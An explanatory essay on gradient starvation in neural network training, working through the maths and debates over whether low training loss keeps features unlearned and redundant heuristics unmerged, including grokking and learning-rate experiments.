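# Gradient starvation and why neural networks keep redundant heuristics once training loss is low

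## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Gradient starvation occurs when a neural network fits its training examples using one property of the input, which shrinks the errors that would push it to learn other useful properties. The network may then fail to learn them. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* to describe frequent features hindering the learning of rarer ones. The term is now used a little more broadly, and *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) applies it to how learning one predictive feature can inhibit learning another. A further argument, based on this effect, is that the same shortage of error also leaves a network's existing heuristics in place, including duplicates, because almost nothing pushes the network to merge them or replace them with something better.

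Take a network that sorts images of handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Someone has tinted the training images, every low digit red and every high digit green. The network can now reach the right answer by colour or by shape. Colour is much the easier of the two, since the network only has to compare the red and green channels, whereas shape requires it to detect strokes and loops and how they join. Before long the network gets every training image right from colour alone. The shapes are still there in every image and still predict the answer. Whether the network ever learns them depends on how much learning signal remains, and according to the argument very little does. (The Colored MNIST test in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) is a noisier version of this case, in which colour matches the label in most training images but not all.)

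### The vocabulary

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network can detect and use to predict the answer, such as the tint or shape of a digit. Neural networks learn their own features, but in older systems people picked them by hand. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a film-review classifier whose features include the number of positive words and whether the review contains an exclamation mark.

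A *heuristic* is a simple rule inside a network, such as "red, therefore low", that gives the right answer, or raises its score, on part of the inputs. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a study of how language models do sums, found neurons that act as heuristics, each responding to a numerical pattern in the input and promoting the answers that go with it. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a network that carries out one computation. It may implement a single heuristic, a collection of them or a proper algorithm. Heuristics are *redundant* when two or more of them in one network produce the same correct answers on many of the same inputs. *Consolidation* means that several heuristics merge into one circuit, or that one circuit replaces them.

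A classifier computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the logits of six answers are 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, and softmax gives the fifth answer a probability of 0.74. The *margin* is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other answers, so it is 2.0 in this example if the fifth answer is correct. When there are two possible answers, a single logit $z$ is enough. The probability of the answer labelled 1 is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the margin is $z$ if that answer is correct and $-z$ if it is wrong.

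*Cross-entropy loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. It is 0.51 at a probability of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 0.999, and it reaches zero only at a probability of 1, which no finite logit can produce. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss by computing the gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and moving every weight a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

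### How the error scales the learning signal

For one training example with label $y$ (1 or 0), predicted probability $p$ and logit $z$, the gradient for any weight $\theta$ in the network is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = (p - y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor is the *residual error*, the gap between the predicted probability and the correct label. The second is the sensitivity of the logit to that weight. In logistic regression, the simplest classifier, this sensitivity is the value of the input feature that the weight multiplies. In a deep network it is a longer expression that also depends on the other weights, but the residual error still multiplies the whole expression. When there are more than two possible answers, each logit has its own residual error, and the contributions add up.

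At a confidence of 0.6 in the right answer, the factor has size 0.4, and at 0.999 it has size 0.001, which is 400 times smaller. Jurafsky and Martin work through a single update on a film review with three positive words and two negative ones. The review's true label is "positive", and all the weights start at zero, so the predicted probability is 0.5. The gradient for the positive-word weight is −0.5 × 3 = −1.5, and at a learning rate of 0.1 that weight rises by 0.15. If the classifier had already given the right answer a probability of 0.999, the same review would have raised the weight by 0.0003.

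The error in the formula depends on the network's confidence in the correct answer rather than on its accuracy. A network that classifies every training example correctly with a confidence of 0.6 still has a residual error of 0.4 on each one to learn from. The argument therefore concerns networks with low training *loss*. The loss also bounds the error. Because $-\ln p$ is never smaller than $1-p$, an average training loss of 0.001 means that the average residual error is at most 0.001 in size. The sensitivity has no such bound and can grow during training.

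*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proves that, in a limiting case, the gradient passed back to the features decays exponentially to zero. The proof assumes that the features are temporarily fixed, that the output weights can fit the data exactly, and that nothing else acts on the weights. It also relies on the error shrinking exponentially, as it does with squared-error loss. Cross-entropy errors shrink more slowly because the logit keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time in the networks that Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed. The gradient then becomes very weak but never quite vanishes, so much of the argument depends on whether its effect is negligible over a long training run.

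### The argument, step by step

1. Gradient descent on cross-entropy loss changes each weight in proportion to the residual errors on the training examples.
2. A network learns some features faster than others and comes to rely on those first.
3. Once these features fit the examples with high confidence, the residual errors on those examples are close to zero.
4. A slower feature that appears in the same examples gets its learning signal only through those residual errors. It therefore stays unlearned, or nearly so.
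5. Merging two heuristics, or putting a better one in their place, also takes changes to the weights. With the residual errors nearly gone, almost nothing drives such changes, and the heuristics that work stay as they are.

Claim (a), from step 4, is that features not yet learned stay unlearned. Claim (b), from step 5, is that heuristics already learned are neither merged nor replaced.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah stated the premise that both share in a comment on Pope's *Hypothesis* (2022). If a circuit already put a probability of about 1 on every correct answer, Shah wrote, the gradients would be zero and the network would never change. He made an exception for weight decay, which many training runs use to shrink all weights steadily regardless of the errors, though he thought that even weight decay often doesn't change circuits when the other gradients are zero. Some networks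 do change long after they have fitted their training data, with a late jump in test accuracy that researchers call grokking. Shah concluded that the memorized answers in these networks cannot have had a probability near 1 in the first place, so the premise is compatible with late change if enough error remained to cause it.

Claim (b) requires more than claim (a). A weak training signal is enough to explain why a network never learns a feature. For heuristics to persist side by side, the network must first have learned them, and the remaining gradient must not point towards merging them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that conventionally trained networks end up in roughly this state, using separate mechanisms for the same concept in different contexts when one would have sufficed. Claim (b) would help explain this outcome, but small residual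 errors are only one possible cause.

### How both claims could be true

The two claims are in tension. Claim (a) alone implies that a network will learn few features, because the first good one starves the rest of gradient. But claim (b) is about networks that hold many heuristics, some of which do the same job. Anyone who accepts both claims has to explain how the network learned the second and third heuristics while there was still training error to learn from.

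A small calculation shows that the same formula can produce either kind of network. It represents each tinted digit by two numbers, a colour reading and a shape reading, both positive for high digits and negative for low ones. The logit is a weighted sum of the two. Each reading has the same strength in every image, though one may be stronger than the other, and both weights start at zero. During training, each weight grows in proportion to the strength of its reading. The logit multiplies the weight by that reading again, so a feature's contribution to the logit is proportional to the square of its strength.

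Suppose the colour reading is five times as strong as the shape reading. Colour then supplies 25/26 of the logit. When the network reaches a confidence of 0.999, the logit is about 6.9, and shape contributes only 0.27 to it. Without colour, the network still gives the right answer, but with a confidence of 0.57, barely above 0.5. This illustrates claim (a), although shape is very weak here rather than absent.

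If the two readings are instead equally strong, each supplies half the logit, about 3.45, and either one alone would give the right answer a confidence of 0.97. The training loss is the same as before, but this network has two redundant heuristics.

The loss doesn't merge the two heuristics either. On the training images it depends only on the sum of their contributions, so shifting weight from colour to shape doesn't change the loss, whether it is high or low. Claim (b) is therefore true in this small model because the gradient never has a component that would trade one heuristic for the other, however large the errors are. This is a different reason from the one the argument gives. In a real network the sensitivities change as the network learns, and there may well be such a component. But the example shows that duplicate heuristics can survive for reasons other than the errors becoming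 small.

The claims are compatible if the network learns the heuristics while its errors are still large. The heuristics may grow together at similar speeds, as in the second calculation, or they may begin on different examples, each where the others still fail, and overlap later. Claim (a) then applies to features learned too late, and claim (b) to heuristics learned early enough. How many are learned early enough depends on how far apart the learning speeds are, which experiments would have to determine.

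### Three views of what training does

The starvation view is that quickly learned features cut off the gradient signal for the rest. Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced this view, and *Gradient Starvation* put it into general mathematical form. Pope's merging view is that training gradually unites shallow circuits into more general ones, because a general circuit is right on more training examples and so is reinforced more often. The low-hanging fruit view, from *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, is that networks collect several shallow circuits because each one still lowers the loss.

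These do not correspond exactly to the two claims. The starvation papers are about features that a network fails to learn, and claim (b) extends their reasoning to a case they were not written for. Some of the support for (b) comes from the low-hanging fruit write-up, which suggests that once a network has a strategy that reduces the loss reasonably well, refining it takes less computation than overhauling it to find a new one, even a simpler one. Pope's hypothesis directly contradicts (b) but is easier to reconcile with (a), at least for a feature that no existing circuit uses.

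Whether training merges redundant heuristics matters to researchers trying to work out a network's internal algorithm. A standard method is ablation, in which they switch off one part and see what the network can no longer do. If two heuristics produce the same answers, switching off either may change almost nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the part was unused. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, found evidence of many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board. The best guess in the report was that the network has no succinct algorithm besides these rules, though the report could not rule one out. A tidier algorithm may turn up in a network trained for longer if training tends to merge such rules, but if they persist, the long list of rules is the algorithm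 and a search for something shorter will fail.

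## The case that working features starve the rest

Two theory papers derive gradient starvation from the equations of gradient descent. Tachet des Combes and colleagues analyse a small network that learns its hidden features, but on very simple data. *Gradient Starvation* allows more varied data but assumes that the network's sensitivities never change.

### How a logit grows

The network of Tachet des Combes and colleagues has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. Output weights then combine the neurons into a single logit. The analysis rests on three assumptions:

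- Any two examples from the same class have a positive inner product, and two examples from different classes have a zero or negative one.
- Before training, each hidden neuron already responds to only one of the two classes.
- Each neuron's output weight starts with the right sign for its class.

Under these assumptions, an update on one class never changes the weights used for the other, so the two classes can be studied separately. The assumptions are very strong because they mean the first layer already separates the classes before training begins.

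To get an exact solution, the paper also supposes that every example in a class is the same vector $x$. Take one neuron with activation $a = w \cdot x$ and output weight $v$, so that the logit is $z = va$. Write $\sigma(-z) = 1/(1+e^{z})$ for the residual error on an example whose correct label is 1. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \|x\|^2\, v\, \sigma(-z), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = a\, \sigma(-z).$$

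If the two layers start in balance, with $a = \|x\| v$, they stay in balance, and the logit obeys

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2\,\|x\|\, z\, \sigma(-z).$$

The middle factor, $z$, appears because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weight. While both weights are small, changing either one barely changes the output. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up as the layers reinforce each other, and slows again as the residual error shrinks. A larger $\|x\|$ or a more frequent class speeds up the whole process, and the time needed to reach a given confidence is roughly inversely proportional to the product of $\|x\|$ and the class frequency.

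### A rarer feature that is just as informative

The starvation result concerns two features inside one class. Every example of the class contains feature A, and a fraction $f$ of them also contain feature B. Neither ever appears in the other class, so either one alone identifies the class perfectly. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the neuron's responses to A and B. Then

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = v\big[f\,\sigma(-v(\alpha+\beta)) + (1-f)\,\sigma(-v\alpha)\big], \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = v f\,\sigma(-v(\alpha+\beta)).$$

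The network learns B only from the examples that contain it. Those examples also contain A, so learning A shrinks their error. The network also learns A from the examples where A appears alone, and the error there is larger because B does not help reduce it. So $\alpha$ always grows at least $1/f$ times as fast as $\beta$, and if it starts at least $1/f$ times as large, it stays at least that much larger.

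Suppose training stops once A alone gives a confidence of 99.99%, which takes a logit of 9.21. If B is always correct but appears in only a tenth of the examples, its own logit can be at most 0.92, so an example containing only B gets a confidence of at most 72%. If B appears in one example in a hundred, that confidence is at most 52%, slightly better than chance.

Starvation accounts for only part of this gap. The network would learn a feature found in a tenth of the examples at a tenth of the speed even if the errors never shrank, and that alone yields the factor $f$ in the bound. Starvation also makes extra training time much less effective. If B appeared without A, the network would take about ten times as long to learn it, but would still learn it. With A present, the errors on B's examples nearly vanish before the network has learned much of B. In a simplified version of these equations,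 with the output weight held fixed, B's contribution at high confidence grows only as the logarithm of A's, and A's grows as the logarithm of training time. B therefore keeps improving, but so slowly that it almost stops.

### Two features of unequal strength

A feature can gain an advantage from its strength as well as its frequency. In the tinted digits example, colour and shape are both correct in every image. Suppose the colour reading has strength 1, the shape reading has strength 0.5, and training runs until the total logit is 5, a confidence of 0.993.

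In a linear model, each feature's contribution is proportional to the square of its strength, as in the earlier calculation. The ratio here is 1 to 0.25, so colour contributes 4 and shape contributes 1. The network has still learned shape, though weakly, and shape alone would give the right answer a confidence of 0.73.

A second layer changes this a great deal. Let each reading pass through its own hidden unit, with the two weights on each path in balance and each path contributing 0.001 to the logit at the start. The contribution $c_i$ of a feature with strength $s_i$ then follows the growth equation above, except that the error now depends on the total:

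$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = 2\, s_i\, c_i\, \sigma(-(c_1+c_2)).$$

Each contribution grows at a rate proportional to its size, and colour's proportional growth rate is twice that of shape, so when colour grows by a factor of $F$, shape grows by $\sqrt{F}$. Colour has to reach about 4.93, which is 4,930 times its starting value. Shape therefore grows by a factor of about 70, the square root of 4,930, and ends at 0.07, bringing the total to the required 5.00.

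Tachet des Combes and colleagues also give a growth equation for deeper networks. With $N$ layers of weights, the logit grows at the rate $N\|x\|^{2/N} z^{2-2/N}\sigma(-z)$, which reduces to the linear model at $N=1$. Applied to each path separately, it gives these results for the same two features:

| Layers of weights | Colour's contribution | Shape's contribution | Confidence from shape alone |
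|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.070 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 4.99 | 0.015 | 0.50 |

Shape is not hard to learn in this example. Without colour, the two-layer network would have brought shape to a logit of 5 in exactly twice the time that colour needs by itself. With colour present, longer training hardly helps shape. Raising the total logit from 5 to 10 takes about 46 times as long as all the training up to 5, and it increases shape's contribution only from 0.07 to 0.10. This is about as strong as the case for claim (a) gets, and it requires only two layers and a twofold difference in feature strength.

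The effect needs small starting weights, though. If each path in the two-layer network begins with a contribution of 0.1 instead of 0.001, shape ends at 0.66, fairly close to the linear result. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) studied this dependence in essentially the same model, a "diagonal" network in which every input has its own path to the output. With large starting weights, the network trains like a linear model and approaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which for the tinted digits is the 4-to-1 split. If training continues forever, the two-layer network instead approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which puts everything on colour. But in the paper's simulations, some of this limiting behaviour appeared only at training losses far below $10^{-100}$, and at ordinary settings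 the networks were between the two extremes. So the theory predicts starvation, but its severity depends on details such as the scale of the starting weights.

Besides strength and frequency, sharing between pathways affects which feature a network learns first. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, describe learning as a race between pathways through a network, and find a bias towards shared representations. In the version of the equations used by *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), this happens because a connection that belongs to several pathways gets a learning signal from all of them, so pathways built from shared connections learn faster. The network may therefore learn a fairly general circuit first, rather than a crude cue. This makes starvation look less harmful than it does with the tinted digits, but sharing, like every other advantage in the race, helps only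 while there are errors left to learn from.

### Starvation in a linearized network

*Gradient Starvation* derives the features from the network and the data, whereas the worked example used features chosen in advance. It assumes an extremely wide network, in which each weight moves so little during training that the sensitivities of the logits to the weights stay at their starting values. The logits are then a fixed matrix times the change in the weights since the start of training, $\hat{y} = \Phi\theta$, where row $i$ of $\Phi$ holds the sensitivities for example $i$ and $\theta$ is the change in the weights.

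Multiplying each row by its example's label, now written as $+1$ or $-1$, makes the matrix give margins instead of logits. The paper factorizes this matrix by singular value decomposition, $Y\Phi = USV^T$, which splits it into independent directions ordered by size. Each direction $j$ counts as one feature, with strength $s_j$ and weight $U_{ij}$ in example $i$. The network's *response* to the feature, written here as $\rho_j$, is the sum of all the margins, each multiplied by the feature's weight in that example.

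With these terms the paper can define starvation exactly. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the response to $j$ at the end of training:

$$\frac{d\rho_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0.$$

The loss is cross-entropy plus an L2 penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. Minimizing it directly is awkward, so the paper switches to an equivalent "dual" problem with one variable per training example, $\alpha_i$, in place of the weights. At the optimum, $\alpha_i$ is simply the residual error on example $i$. The dual variables evolve as

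$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \eta\left[\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\, U S^2 U^T \alpha\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. These variables take a different route from the actual weights during training, but they end at the same solution.

The end point is easier to read than the dynamics. There the bracket is zero. Its first term is the margin of each example, and the second shows where that margin comes from: a sum over all the examples, in which each one counts in proportion to its own residual error and to the features it shares with the example in question. If two examples share a strong feature, fitting one of them raises the margin of the other and lowers its error. The responses at the end point are

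$$\rho^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, S^2 U^T \alpha^*,$$

so the response to a feature is its squared strength times the weighted errors that remain on the examples containing it. A strong feature that lowers those errors can therefore lower the response to a weaker one. In this setting the errors never vanish altogether, because weight decay keeps shrinking the weights and only a remaining error can hold them up.

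The equations come apart into independent pieces in two special cases: when all features are equally strong, and when each feature belongs to a single example. Theorem 2 of the paper starts from the second case and mixes two features slightly, by an amount $\delta > 0$. To first order in $\delta$, the derivative $d\rho_2^*/d(s_1^2)$ is a negative multiple of

$$\delta\left(e^{W(1+s_1^2/\lambda)} - e^{W(1+s_2^2/\lambda)}\right),$$

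where $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $xe^x$. Since $W$ increases with its argument, the derivative is negative whenever feature 1 is the stronger. The stronger feature starves the weaker one.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The toy case that the paper plots gives a rough idea of the size. It has two examples, fairly strong mixing of the features (weights of 0.8 and 0.6) and a second feature of fixed strength 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the end-point equations give a response to the first feature that rises from 1.46 to 3.62 as that feature's strength rises from 2 to 6, while the response to the second falls from 0.21 to 0.16. The second feature loses about a quarter of an already small response, so starvation as defined can be quite mild.

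The same paper includes a demonstration that looks more drastic, using an ordinary two-layer network with 500 hidden ReLU neurons. The data are points in a plane, arranged as two interlocking half-moons. When a narrow vertical gap separated the classes, the network learned to distinguish them by the horizontal coordinate alone. After a slight shift of the points closed the gap, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. With the gap open, it did not learn the curved boundary even with longer training, weight decay, two other common regularizers or a different optimizer.

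### Spectral decoupling

The analysis suggests a remedy. *Gradient Starvation* replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the logits, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat{y}\|^2$, and calls the method spectral decoupling. In the dual equation the new penalty cancels the matrix $S^2$, leaving

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \eta\left[\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha\right].$$

Each $\alpha_i$ now evolves alone, whatever features its example shares with others.

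The same result follows more directly from the loss. Since the labels are $\pm 1$, a squared logit equals the squared margin, so each example with margin $m$ contributes $\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$. This is lowest where $\lambda m = \sigma(-m)$, which has the same solution for every example. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the best margin is about 3.4. A strong feature can no longer push some examples far beyond this margin without penalty while others only just pass. To bring every example to the same margin, the network has to use whatever features tell the examples apart, including weak ones. At the optimum, no response depends on any feature's strength, so the derivative in the definition of starvation is zero.

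The half-moon network learned a curved boundary with this penalty, which also improved results in the paper's image experiments. This is decent evidence that overconfidence in the first feature was hindering the learning of other features, at least in those tasks.

### Where the theorem stops

A linearized network cannot build new features because its sensitivities are fixed. The theorem therefore leaves out the compound growth that reduced shape's contribution from 1.00 to 0.07 in the worked example, and in this respect it probably understates gradient starvation. The paper's experiments used ordinary networks partly because the theory covers only linearized ones.

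The restriction to two classes looks less serious. An appendix to the paper extends the dual form to more classes. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) gives the corresponding equations for a language model's output layer, which may have tens of thousands of possible answers. The gradient for each answer's weights is still that answer's residual error times the model's internal representation of the text, so a confident correct prediction shrinks the gradient there too.

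Theorem 2 also covers only two features in two examples. Its $\delta$ is positive, which means that the stronger feature helps slightly on the weaker one's example, while the weaker feature slightly misleads on the stronger one's. A negative $\delta$ would reverse the sign of the first-order effect. The paper argues that the same reasoning extends to more features, taken in pairs, but does not prove it.

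The optimum depends on weight decay. When a network can separate the training data perfectly, cross-entropy without weight decay has no finite optimum, because larger weights always lower the loss further. The responses $\rho^*$ then don't exist, so the definition of starvation doesn't apply. The worked example is more useful for training without weight decay, because it follows the contributions over time instead of comparing end points.

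The paper's definition of a feature is the most awkward limit for the present question. It defines features as singular directions, which need not match properties that a person would name. In the tinted digits of the worked example, colour and shape have the same two strengths in every image, so all rows of the margin matrix are identical. Its decomposition then has only one direction with nonzero strength, a blend of colour and shape. By the paper's definition this is a single feature, so no feature can starve another. Spectral decoupling would not help either. A penalty on the logit scales the learning signal for both contributions by the same factor, so it can end training at a lower total but cannot move any of that total from colour to shape. The same holds for squared-error loss, although *Gradient Starvation* conjectures that networks trained with it are more robust because they avoid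 starvation. Under any loss computed from the logit, both contributions share the same error, which cancels out of their ratio. Spectral decoupling therefore cannot help when heuristics are redundant on every training example, only when the features differ somewhere in the data, for example in a few images where the colour is wrong.

### From unlearned features to unmerged heuristics

In the earlier linear model of the tinted digits, the gradient never pointed towards trading one heuristic for the other, whatever the loss. The same is true, in any network, of a change that leaves the training outputs unchanged. Under claim (b), by contrast, merging heuristics stalls because too little residual error remains, just as learning a new feature does.

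Let $J$ be the matrix of sensitivities of all the training logits to all the weights, and let $r$ be the list of residual errors. The gradient of the loss is $J^T r$. Now take a small change to the weights, $v$, that leaves every training logit as it was, so that $Jv = 0$. The component of the gradient in that direction is

$$v^T J^T r = (Jv)^T r = 0.$$

The result is zero however large or small the errors in $r$ are. If merging two heuristics leaves the outputs unchanged, gradient descent on the loss does not favour merging them, either early in training, when the network gets half the answers wrong, or at the end.

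This is familiar from the study of symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss unchanged. A survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), describes symmetry directions as perpendicular to the gradient and lying along surfaces of equal loss. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) characterizes symmetries in general as perpendicular to the path that training follows. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows that many symmetries also have a quantity that stays constant under gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. In the network of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, for example, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the logit unchanged, and the corresponding quantity $a^2 - \|x\|^2 v^2$ keeps its starting value throughout training. This result does not cover larger steps, which can make such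 quantities drift, or weight decay, which acts on the weights directly.

Low loss is a good explanation of why training does little to find a better rule, but it doesn't explain why equivalent rules stay separate. A better rule whose only advantage is on inputs outside the training data gets no gradient for that advantage at any loss.

A zero gradient along the direction of exchange does not keep the balance between two heuristics fixed throughout training. In the two-layer example, colour and shape start level and end at 4.93 to 0.07. Colour compounds faster, so its share grows as the total logit rises. That rise depends on the residual error, so the shares almost stop changing once the error is nearly gone. Low loss can therefore preserve a pair of unequal heuristics that further learning would have made more unequal, which partly supports the original argument.

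Equally strong duplicates show no such drift in the two-layer model. Suppose two paths carry the same feature and start with contributions of 0.001 and 0.002. They grow at the same proportional rate, so when the total reaches 5 they contribute 1.67 and 3.33, still a ratio of one to two. In the three-layer model, a path's proportional growth rate rises with its size, so a small lead widens and the same starting values end at about 0.05 and 4.95. Depth can therefore prevent a duplicate from becoming established, which supports claim (a). Neither model has a mechanism that merges two duplicates once both are large and the errors are gone.

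### The cost of removing what works

Some replacements do change the network's outputs along the way, which can raise the loss. If a working heuristic weakens before the new one is ready, the network becomes less accurate or less confident, and gradient descent then works against the change. Commenters on Pope's hypothesis debated a version of this barrier argument.

In the two-layer example, halving colour's contribution from 4.93 to 2.46 raises the loss from about 0.007 to 0.076. The errors become eleven times as large, but they mostly rebuild colour, which is still by far the larger contribution. When the total is back at 5, colour stands at 4.90 and shape at 0.10. If all of colour's weights were set to zero, colour could not regrow, because its growth is proportional to its size. Shape would then get the full error signal, and the network would learn it. Small errors therefore only partly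 explain why a network is hard to change, since the larger errors that follow a disturbance mostly restore the old solution.

A barrier is not inevitable, however. In the same example, the network could repeatedly trade a little colour for an equal amount of shape, keeping the total constant. The loss is flat along that route, and the only obstacle is that nothing drives the weights along it. Barriers arise when a change cannot proceed in matched steps. For example, an algorithm with several parts may be useless, or even harmful, until every part works, and it may need neurons that the old heuristic uses.

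Spare neurons make a new rule easier to learn, because the network can build it beside the old one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) observed something like this in small networks trained on strings of bits, where a simple shortcut usually predicted the label but a more complex pattern was the real rule. The neurons that learned the real rule were ones that had not picked up the shortcut early in training. The neurons that had picked it up kept their higher weights on the shortcut's bits throughout. In these networks, learning the real rule neither required nor caused the removal of the shortcut.

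Redundancy also lowers the barrier. In the earlier example of two equally strong heuristics, deleting one raises the loss from 0.001 to only 0.03, compared with 0.69 for a network that guesses. The barrier argument is therefore strongest for a heuristic with no duplicate and weakest for the duplicates that claim (b) is about. Still, the gradient of the loss will not move a network over even a low barrier, because crossing it raises the loss.

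The height of such barriers in large networks has to be measured. Researchers had long studied whether paths of low loss join separately trained networks, but *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) points out that this work ignored which mechanism each network used. It had remained unclear whether such a path could join a classifier that relies on an object's background to one that relies on its shape. Even where such a path exists, gradient descent would not follow it unless something pushed the weights along it.

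## The case that training merges heuristics into general circuits

In Pope's merging view, reinforcement from many training examples at once could push a network along such a path. Random noise in the training updates may do so too, and the theory behind the noise explanation is much better developed.

### Reinforcement from many examples

Pope wanted to explain grokking in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned modular arithmetic. The networks had memorized answers that already fitted the training data, so it was unclear why gradient descent would replace those answers with a rule that also worked on new examples.

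Pope argues that each training example strengthens the circuits that help with it, which favours circuits that help with many examples. Narrow circuits, which help with few, are easier to form, but updates on other examples tend to damage them, weight decay shrinks them, and few examples help them recover. Over a long training run, the general circuits take over. "General" here refers only to the number of training examples a circuit gets right, so a general circuit may still fail on new inputs.

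Pope illustrates this with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that detect particular items in the input and pass on information about them. Suppose a network has to memorize the answers to two input pairs. It could use two heads, each detecting one pair and producing its answer, or a single head that detects either pair and produces the matching answer. Both versions only memorize, but every appearance of either pair reinforces the single head, while only one pair reinforces each of the two narrow heads.

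The growth equation for two-layer networks gives a rough estimate of this advantage. Suppose all three heads start with a contribution of 0.001 to the right answer's logit and differ only in how many pairs they apply to. The general head then grows at twice the proportional rate of the narrow ones. When the logit for each pair reaches 5, the general head contributes 4.93 and the narrow one 0.07, the same split as between colour and shape.

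The order of learning matters a great deal, though. If the narrow heads have already reached 5 while the general head is still at 0.001, further training to a logit of 10 raises the general head only to 0.004 and the narrow heads to almost 10. More frequent reinforcement explains why a general circuit outgrows narrow ones when they start at the same strength, but not why it would displace narrow ones that were learned first, which is what claim (b) is about.

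So the hypothesis depends on some process that weakens the narrow circuits. Pope compares it to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task loses the first. In the idealized example, training on the second pair wouldn't change a head that responds only to the first, because that head has no effect on the second pair's logits. Real circuits probably do interfere, since they share weights and respond a little to inputs outside their main function. But the interfering updates are also proportional to residual errors, so at low loss the damage slows down along with the reinforcement. Weight decay does not slow down in this way, and a later account of grokking relies on it to favour circuits that produce the same logit from smaller weights.

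### Loss spikes

The post's most direct evidence for merging is the loss curve from a replication of the grokking experiments. After the network memorizes the training data, its training loss spikes repeatedly, and its validation loss, measured on held-out examples, spikes at the same times. Pope thinks that at each spike a general circuit replaces several shallow ones at once. On this reading, the network goes through intermediate stages in which circuits are right on part of the input range, until a single circuit computes the whole function.

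Pope was unsure why a merger would raise the loss, and guessed that the old and new circuits both respond to the same inputs for a while and disrupt the output. But if their logits simply add, two circuits that promote the same right answer should lower the loss, so the guess needs another assumption. Shah suggested that the spikes might instead be failed attempts to find the general circuit. Nobody in the thread examined the network's internals to test either explanation.

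To test this, Pope proposed measuring how much each neuron matters to each prediction as training goes on. If circuits merge, a small group of neurons should become important for many different outputs, and deleting those neurons should do more and more damage. Pope acknowledged that even this result would not show that frequent reinforcement was the cause. In the post, Pope called the hypothesis probably true but unconfirmed, and two weeks later, replying to Hebbar's question *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?* (2022), was not certain that it was correct.

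### Small gradients

Shah explained grokking differently. Memorizing is complicated, and each memorized answer is reinforced by just one example, so the network may stop at a confidence of, say, 0.95. Its weights then drift more or less at random until they reach the general solution, which is simpler and can easily reach a confidence of 0.99. Shah objected to Pope that once memorization has made the errors small, the gradients are too small for a quick switch, even if a general circuit is available.

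This is the premise of the starvation view, but Shah did not infer claim (b) from it. Shah thought shallow circuits probably combine into general ones in most networks, which would explain their smooth loss curves. Grokking would then be the exception, occurring in tasks with no intermediate steps between memorizing and the true rule. The disagreement was therefore mostly about a few unusual tasks.

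One observation in the post is hard for both explanations to account for. The validation loss began to fall at about step 13,000, roughly 10,000 steps before the training loss did. Pope inferred that whatever started the generalization was not reducing the training loss, and Shah agreed that the random-search explanation did not predict this. But Pope's main mechanism, reinforcement for correct answers, has the same problem because it also works by reducing the training loss. The early improvement looks more like a drift through solutions that fit the training data about equally well, which noise or weight decay would explain better.

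### The learning-rate experiments

If small gradients were the only thing slowing the switch, larger steps should speed it up. Shah suggested multiplying the learning rate by 100 once grokking had clearly begun. Another commenter, Tom Lieberum, tried this on modular addition. A hundredfold increase ruined accuracy, but a tenfold increase cut the generalizing phase from about 1,700 steps to 150. Shah at first counted this as fairly strong evidence against Pope.

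It did not hold up. Lieberum had raised the rate at step 300, but the default run needed 500 steps to fit all its training examples, so memorization was not yet complete. The data split was also doubtful. If $x+y$ was in the training set and $y+x$ in the validation set, a network could get many validation answers right just by learning that order doesn't matter.

Pope then trained a network at the normal learning rate for 1,000 steps before raising the rate. With a fiftyfold increase the network generalized sooner than usual, but with a tenfold increase it never did. In both runs the training accuracy immediately dropped to the level of the validation accuracy. Lieberum then tried harder tasks and found that no increase helped on a permutation task. On modular division, using five times the normal rate from the start worked very well, but switching to that rate after grokking had begun destroyed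 the progress.

Shah accepted that the prediction had failed. That doesn't confirm Pope's account, since Pope had pointed out that either account could explain faster learning at a higher learning rate. The larger steps also destroyed the memorized solution, so the experiments could not show how a network moves from one solution to another while its loss stays low.

### Metal grains and multipliers

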